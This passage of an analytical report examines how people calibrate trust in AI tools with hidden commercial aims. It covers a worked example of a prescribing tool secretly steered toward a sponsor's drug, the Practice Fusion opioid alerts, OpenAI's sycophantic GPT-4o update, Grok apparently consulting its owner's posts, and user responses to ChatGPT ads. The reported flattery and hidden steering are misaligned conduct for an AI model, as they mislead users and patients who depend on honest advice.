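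Their answers to the prompt show why it failed. They said the list contained the right diagnosis 87% of the time when it did and 64% of the time when it did not. The question made them consider whether to trust the AI but gave them no new information to help them decide, and they mostly answered yes. Afterwards, the prompted physicians estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5%, while the others estimated 45%, which was about right. With only ten people in each group, this difference was not significant either, but it does not suggest that the prompt made anyone more sceptical.

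Better evidence that warnings work comes from outside medicine. Sakamoto and colleagues cite a simulation of drone operation in which people performed better if the system warned them when they were relying too heavily on an AI whose accuracy had dropped. Unlike the prompt to the physicians, this warning gave people information, because it reflected an actual change in the AI's accuracy.

Few medical studies have examined whether trust in AI is deserved. Only 57 of the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed measured trust, mostly by questionnaire, and only 6 compared it with how well the AI performed. They conclude that the literature is not sufficient to determine whether clinicians rely on AI more or less than their stated trust suggests, or by how much. The medical evidence therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the pattern in the chatbot experiments, where ratings of trust fell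 more than willingness to follow advice.

### Why a hidden aim is harder to calibrate to than random error

All of these tools assume that any mistakes the AI makes are honest. Deliberate steering happens mostly where the patient's and the sponsor's interests diverge, and an average accuracy figure hides this pattern.

Suppose a hospital tests two prescribing tools on 2,000 cases, and each gives the right advice in 1,800 of them (90%). One tool is honest and makes its mistakes at random. The other is steered toward the drug of a secret sponsor, which is a plausible choice in 200 of the cases. The steered tool is right in only 90 of those 200 cases (45%), but in 1,710 of the other 1,800 (95%). A doctor working alone is right 80% of the time in both kinds of case.

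| What the doctor does with the steered tool | Ordinary cases decided correctly (of 1,800) | Sponsor's cases decided correctly (of 200) | All cases decided correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1,440 | 160 | 80% |
| Always follows it | 1,710 | 90 | 90% |
| Follows it in a random half of cases | 1,575 | 125 | 85% |
| Follows it except in the sponsor's cases | 1,710 | 160 | 93.5% |

A doctor who knows only the 90% figure should follow either tool every time. This is good policy in every kind of case with the honest tool, but with the steered tool she makes 110 mistakes in the sponsor's cases, compared with 40 if she worked alone.

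Discovering that the tool has a hidden aim helps her only if she also learns which cases it affects. If she just becomes suspicious and follows the tool half the time, she makes 300 mistakes in total instead of 200, so her patients are worse off even though she was right to trust the tool less. She needs to keep her trust high in ordinary cases and lower it in cases involving the sponsor's drug. She could even give extra weight to advice *against* that drug, because the tool is biased toward recommending it.

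The doctor is unlikely to detect the problem from experience. In a typical run of 20 cases, she would meet two of the sponsor's cases and see about two mistakes, one of them in an ordinary case, which wouldn't suggest a pattern. The tool's good advice on infections and blood pressure also raises her trust in what it recommends for pain. Feedback is even worse with opioids, because addiction may develop slowly and another doctor may treat it.

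Confidence scores can fail in the same way. If the steered tool reports 90% confidence every time, its score matches its accuracy across all 2,000 cases but is double its accuracy in the sponsor's cases. A hospital that compared the scores only with overall accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Explanations can support a hidden aim. Practice Fusion's alert collected pain scores first, which gave doctors a medical reason for the menu that followed. Its designers did not have it recommend opioids to every patient, which would have aroused suspicion. An explanation that cited the patient's real pain scores would have been accurate, but it would have left out the payment that put opioid therapy on the menu. Telling people about an interest is not always enough either, as shown by the investors who knew that their bank stood to gain and still took its chatbot's advice to choose the worse fund.

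A sponsor can also profit from what a system omits. Karraz and Shahin propose the term *AI omission trust* for the habit of treating the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well. They offer no data, but the reasoning is sound for any warning system with a good reputation, because the more users trust it to catch problems, the more the lack of an alert reassures them. Practice Fusion's software routinely warned doctors about drug interactions, allergies and doses. A doctor used to those warnings could reasonably have been reassured by the lack of one about addiction. Methods that make doctors examine recommendations more carefully do not help when the system makes none.

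Calibrating trust to a hidden aim therefore depends on people who can group cases by who profits. Li and Zhou did this years later with public data and found that prescriptions rose for the kind of opioid the sponsor sold but not for the kind it did not promote. The companies had done it much earlier. According to the magazine Filter, documents released in the criminal case show that the companies found that doctors who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than their peers, and took this as proof that the product worked.

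The settlement tried to give independent parties such knowledge. It required Practice Fusion to have an outside organisation review and approve any sponsored alert before use, and to publish documents about its conduct. Prosecutors later accused the company of breaking the agreement, and *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Vermont, announced that the dispute had been resolved. If a model had learned to favour a drug during training, reviewers would have to test it on cases in which the sponsor's drug is a tempting but wrong choice and report those results separately, because reading the rules would not be enough.

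### How clinicians and patients see commercial developers

Many clinicians and patients already distrust the companies involved. In *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 staff and 129 patients of Norwegian clinics that test nerve and brain function, asking whom they trusted to store and use their health data securely, lawfully and ethically to train AI.

| Organisation using the data | Staff who trust it | Patients who trust it |
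|---|---|---|
| Public healthcare providers | 78% | 86% |
| Universities and research institutes | 71% | 72% |
| Private healthcare providers | 31% | 23% |
| Industry or commercial suppliers | 8% | 11% |

The same people were generally positive about using AI in these clinics. Their doubts were evidently about who was behind it, or in this field's terms, about integrity and benevolence more than ability. But the question was about data, and someone who expects a company to misuse her records may still trust its software to interpret a nerve test. The gap may also be smaller elsewhere, because Norwegians have unusually high trust in public institutions and only 11% of invited patients took part.

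*Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviews 44 studies in which patients, clinicians, researchers and health managers discussed AI for diagnosis. One study, based on interviews with 20 people who mostly worked in genetics and computational biology, concluded that trust in such a system depends on its reliability, its competence and its "intentions". Participants in many of the 44 studies discussed systems that did not yet exist, so their answers show what they expect to care about, but cannot show how they would react to discovering that a tool they had used for years had a sponsor.

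Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist near Atlanta, had used Practice Fusion for five years when she learned of the opioid deal, although she did not remember seeing the alert. "It's evil," she said in BloombergQuint's *Health-Records Company Pushed Opioids to Doctors in Secret Deal With Drugmaker*. She put much of the blame on a system that forces doctors to use records made for profit without regulating them accordingly, and thought it "almost inevitable" that somebody would manipulate them. Her reaction proves little about other doctors, but she blamed the company and the market, much as participants in the policy experiment blamed the campaign behind the chatbot.

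Doctors who feel as she does may have little choice but to carry on. The American government offered doctors up to $44,000 each for using certified electronic records, and Li and Zhou found that in a given year only about 0.3% of the doctors in that programme switched to a vendor other than Practice Fusion. That figure predates the scandal, so it shows how rarely doctors change systems in normal times, not how many left once they knew. Still, a practice that wants to leave must move its patients' histories to new software and retrain its staff. The Department of Justice alleged that Practice Fusion had made leaving harder by disabling a feature for exporting patient records and requiring doctors to ask the company for them.

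People may use a system they don't trust, and in medicine this can be sensible. A doctor may despise the company that makes her record system and still need its allergy warnings. Patients have even less control. In Dunker and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents worried that staff would rely too much on the AI's answers, but the clinic chooses the supplier, and a patient who objects may have to find another clinic.

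## Whether people stop using AI products after a gap is revealed

If discovering a gap drives people away, the departures should be easiest to see among consumer chatbots, because someone using a chatbot at home can switch to a rival in seconds, while a medical practice may need months to leave its record system. There is some record of what users did after several revelations since 2025 about ChatGPT and about Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

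### What would count as evidence

A fall in use after a revelation is weak evidence that the revelation caused it, because use might have fallen anyway. Researchers usually address this by comparing the product with a similar one that the revelation did not affect. Suppose the bookshop's chatbot has 100,000 weekly customers before a newspaper exposes its sponsored titles and 95,000 a month later, while a rival shop's chatbot grows from 50,000 to 52,000. If the first chatbot would also have grown by 4% without the exposure, it would have reached 104,000 customers, so the exposure reduced its weekly customers by 9,000.

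But the rival's 2,000 new customers may have come from the first shop. In that case, neither shop would have grown without the exposure, and the first shop lost only 5,000 customers because of it. The best comparison is a similar product that departing users would not switch to, which is hard to find among chatbots.

Researchers without a comparison product can project the earlier trend forward and look for a break from it. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with AI companions, used this method to examine daily sentiment and topics in an online forum around OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025. It estimated the immediate jump separately from the later change in slope. In data on the number of people using a product, a drop that soon reverses would suggest a brief protest, while a lasting change in slope would suggest that people keep leaving or that fewer are joining.

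Other events can still obscure how a revealed gap affects usage. Publicity from a scandal may attract curious newcomers while regular users leave. A rival may launch a better model in the same week. Saved conversations and habit discourage people from leaving a product, though perhaps not by much. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 20% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor after a moderate price rise, and another 14.5% said they would stop using AI tools. People may also stay because the alternatives have the same fault. Someone who leaves ChatGPT over advertising gains little by moving to Microsoft's Copilot, which has had ads since 2023.

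### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the aim as making the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreement. Engineers changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

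Accounts differ on how much OpenAI knew. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, although some testers felt the model was slightly off. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about the problem before the launch. It also reports that people in the trial were more likely to come back daily, and that this outweighed the team's doubts. If so, the update comes close to having a hidden aim, because OpenAI knew about the sycophancy and released the update partly to increase return visits.

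The episode did not visibly slow ChatGPT's growth. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that weekly users rose from under 400 million in January 2025 toward 800 million over the following months. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, so few users had to decide whether to leave. With growth that fast, several million people could also have left without it showing in the totals.

Later events are better evidence of what users wanted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time that the restored version was also too flattering. In August, the less validating GPT-5 became the default, and some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Some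 people evidently still wanted the warmer chatbot months after OpenAI had publicly admitted the flattery, which is consistent with the experiments on sycophantic chatbots. However, the message to employees was a manager's diagnosis under competitive pressure, and other companies' products may explain the weak growth better.

### Grok and its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 as "the most intelligent model in the world". In the same week, as Platformer's *Grok is on the rocks* (2025) recounts, Grok produced antisemitic comments and called itself MechaHitler. It also seemed to search Musk's posts before answering, in order to shape its views. The second discovery is closer to a gap in intent. A user who asks about politics and expects an independent answer may instead receive the owner's opinion. It is less clear whether anybody had told the model to consult Musk or whether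 the habit emerged from training. xAI announced on 16 July that it had updated the model to deal with both problems.

Use of Grok went up. Daily downloads of its iPhone app rose from 52,000 before the new model's launch to 197,000 in mid-July, and daily revenue more than quadrupled within two days, according to data from the app-tracking firm Appfigures cited in MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns*. The gain lasted at least through the summer. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* reports that monthly mobile revenue after store fees rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August.

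The new model launched at the same time as the scandal, so revenue might have risen further without the scandal. These figures show only that any loss from the discovery was smaller than the gain from the launch, the new features and Musk's promotion. Many of Grok's users also come from X, Musk's social network, and some of them may like a chatbot that agrees with him, in which case the discovery revealed no conflict with their own aims.

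Grok's decline in 2026 is also hard to interpret. Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead* reports that downloads fell by nearly 60% from January, after a controversy over deepfake images. But downloads had surged around the time of that controversy, so measuring from that peak exaggerates the decline. Downloads also count new users, so they can fall sharply even if every existing user stays.

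### Advertising in ChatGPT

In May 2024 Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and described ads as "a last resort" for OpenAI's business, according to PC Gamer's *Here we go*. On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that the ads are labeled, appear separately from the answers and do not influence them.

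OpenAI announced the ads openly, and calling ads a last resort had not ruled them out. The gap is between what the company's head once said he wanted and what the company later did. Users might reasonably take the reversal as evidence about the company's other assurances, including the one about independent answers, but nobody has shown that assurance is false.

Surveys before and around the launch found that many people expected ads to lower their trust in AI, but few planned to stop using it. EMARKETER's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI* reports an Ipsos survey of 1,085 American adults, in which 63% said that ads would make them trust AI search results less. A few days later, the research firm Forrester surveyed 409 users of AI tools in the United States, Britain and Canada. Its *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that 83%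 said they would keep using free versions with ads, and 6% said they would start paying. If both results held for the same population, at least 46% of people (63 + 83 − 100) would trust the answers less but keep using the free tools. This is only a rough indication, because the samples differ and Forrester did not weight its own to represent any country.

People's answers about ads in AI tools depend heavily on how the question is worded. YouGov found that 66% of British users were open to ads if these kept the tools free, while 21% preferred to pay. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, asked 48 people about ads within a chatbot's responses, and 64.6% called them unacceptable, while 4.2% called them acceptable. More than a third of the comments concerned trust and objectivity, and one participant feared "unconscious biased choices" from hidden advertisements.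 People seem much more willing to accept an ad beside an answer than one that might have shaped it.

Actual behaviour is harder to establish. OpenAI announced in March that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that users seldom dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures and did not explain the metrics. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) note in *Monetizing Intelligence* that by 31 August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. This figure shows that many people still see the ads, but it would also rise if OpenAI found more advertisers or entered more countries.

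OpenAI introduced the ads at different times in different countries, which would allow a much better test. American users saw them from February, while British, Mexican, Brazilian, Japanese and South Korean users saw none until later in the year. Suppose that American free users each sent 6% fewer messages in the first three months, and British free users 2% fewer. The ads would then account for a fall of about 4 percentage points, provided that nothing else had changed in one country but not the other. OpenAI could also count the free users who accepted a lower daily message limit in return for no ads. This would be better evidence than a survey answer, because those users gave up messages to avoid the ads.

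### The defence agreement

The largest recorded reaction concerned OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon rather than how its chatbot worked. In late February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later conceded that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

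Critics objected to the company's conduct. Nobody had discovered that ChatGPT was secretly serving the military while helping users with everyday tasks. The episode therefore tests whether people leave a company they disapprove of, which is related to benevolence and integrity, but not whether they leave after discovering a hidden aim in a product.

Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published estimates from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower:

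| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| US downloads, Saturday 28 February compared with Friday | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, Saturday compared with Friday | −13% | +5% |
| US daily users, Sunday compared with Saturday | −5% | +8% |
| Worldwide daily users, Monday compared with Sunday | +3% | +10% |

News reports focused on another of Lee's figures, a 295% rise in American uninstalls of ChatGPT on the Saturday. That is almost four times Friday's total, but Lee does not give the number of uninstalls for either day. Over four days, uninstalls averaged three times their usual level. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app each day (an invented figure), four such days would remove an extra 0.8% of users. Some people who deleted the app may have kept using the website.

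The fall in daily users is also hard to interpret because it happened on a weekend, and many people use ChatGPT for work. Lee puts American daily users down by only 2% compared with the previous week. Some of that loss would probably have happened anyway, since Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the app had already lost American daily users for four months in a row. Its share of daily users among the seven leading chatbot apps had fallen from 57% in August to 42% in February, with most of the lost share going to Google's Gemini.

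Claude's growth looks more dramatic because Claude was small. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times larger, so a 10% rise in Claude's users equals less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's. Claude had also been climbing before the dispute. It rose from 124th place in Apple's American app store in late January to first on 28 February. During that period, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked ads in ChatGPT. Apptopia credits most of the rise to a better product and to campaigns that encouraged people to install it. That explanation may understate the dispute's effect, since Claude made the final jump to first place on the weekend of OpenAI's announcement.

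There is little evidence about how long the effect lasted. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed representative samples of Americans three times after the deal. The share who had used Claude in the past week was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April. This suggests that Claude kept its new users for at least a month. However, there was no survey before the deal, and the upward trend was only just statistically significant. Epoch AI tested only whether use of each service rose, so its results do not rule out a fall for ChatGPT.

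Subscription receipts cover a longer period. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* follows Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. Of those who had paid for both, 24.7% ended up with only Claude and 5.0% with only ChatGPT. This fits the prediction that people with a good alternative leave first. But people with two subscriptions have an obvious reason to cancel one, and the receipts do not show whether they did so because of the Pentagon, the price or the quality of the answers.

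Most people who left ChatGPT kept using AI. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* describes a protest in San Francisco where most of those interviewed used AI regularly, and many had recently switched from ChatGPT to another chatbot. The boycott campaign claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, including those who only shared a post. Even if all of them had cancelled, they would have been less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) found that ChatGPT was still the most commonly preferred AI tool among American users in August, at 33.7%.

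Still, this episode led to a visible protest, while the discoveries about Grok and GPT-4o had no visible effect on use. One reason may be that a rival had publicly taken the opposite position, so unhappy users knew where to go. They also did not have to work out whether the chatbot's answers were biased, which the experiments found people seldom manage to do.

### Growing use and growing distrust

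OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. Yet Our World in Data compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found more negative than positive views in all five. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 American adults, majorities thought that AI was advancing too quickly and would put their personal information at risk. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that in the same survey, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% two years before, while only 16% expected AI to benefit society.

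The critics and the users overlap. Even if all of the 16% who expect AI to benefit society used chatbots, they would make up only a third of users, so at least two-thirds of American chatbot users do not expect that benefit. A person can find a chatbot useful for her own letters while worrying about what the technology will do to jobs or elections, and giving it up would not prevent harm to either. By the earlier calculation, it can also be sensible to keep following a system that one distrusts. However, these surveys cover AI in general, so they do not measure how people respond when they discover a gap in a product they use.

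A rising total can also hide departures. The reported number of weekly users rose by roughly 300 million between early 2026 and September, but the increase would have been the same if 45 million people had left in disgust and 345 million had joined. Apptopia estimates that ChatGPT's churn rate (the share of users who stop using an app in a given period) was 25% in February, the lowest of the apps it tracked. With that much ordinary turnover, outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect a rise of one or two percentage points caused by a scandal.

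Usage totals are even worse at showing when people keep using a product but become more careful. For *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 British and American ChatGPT users who had received false or misleading answers, and interviewed 12 of them. "Banal deception" refers to answers that mislead without any motive behind them. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated ones (42%), so these users had mostly found faults rather than hidden aims.

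After such answers, 54.1% carried on as before, 38.6% used ChatGPT less and 7.3% decided to stop. If everyone had previously sent the same number of messages and those who cut down now sent half as many, the number of messages would fall by about 27%, but the number of monthly users would fall by only 7%. The survey probably understates how many people quit, because Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who had used ChatGPT in the past six months. It also relies on what people remembered doing.

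Eight of the 12 interviewees used ChatGPT less for the kind of task where it had misled them, and one had "kind of gone back to Google". Three others used it as before because they gave it simple tasks where they could easily spot mistakes. Most interviewees decided whether to check an answer based on how much depended on it. They became more cautious after misleading answers but came to trust ChatGPT more when they saw advantages in using it. In the survey, how worthwhile people found ChatGPT was closely related to whether they kept using it.

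Some users also keep using a product but become guarded about what they reveal. Ji and colleagues report that in a May 2026 survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* reports that 25% of people in the same survey would let the assistant remember their conversations but not use them for ads.

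Caution helps less when users cannot judge the answer. Only one of Zhan and colleagues' interviewees, a solicitor, checked almost everything, and he admitted that he would take ChatGPT's answer "as the truth" when a question fell outside his knowledge.
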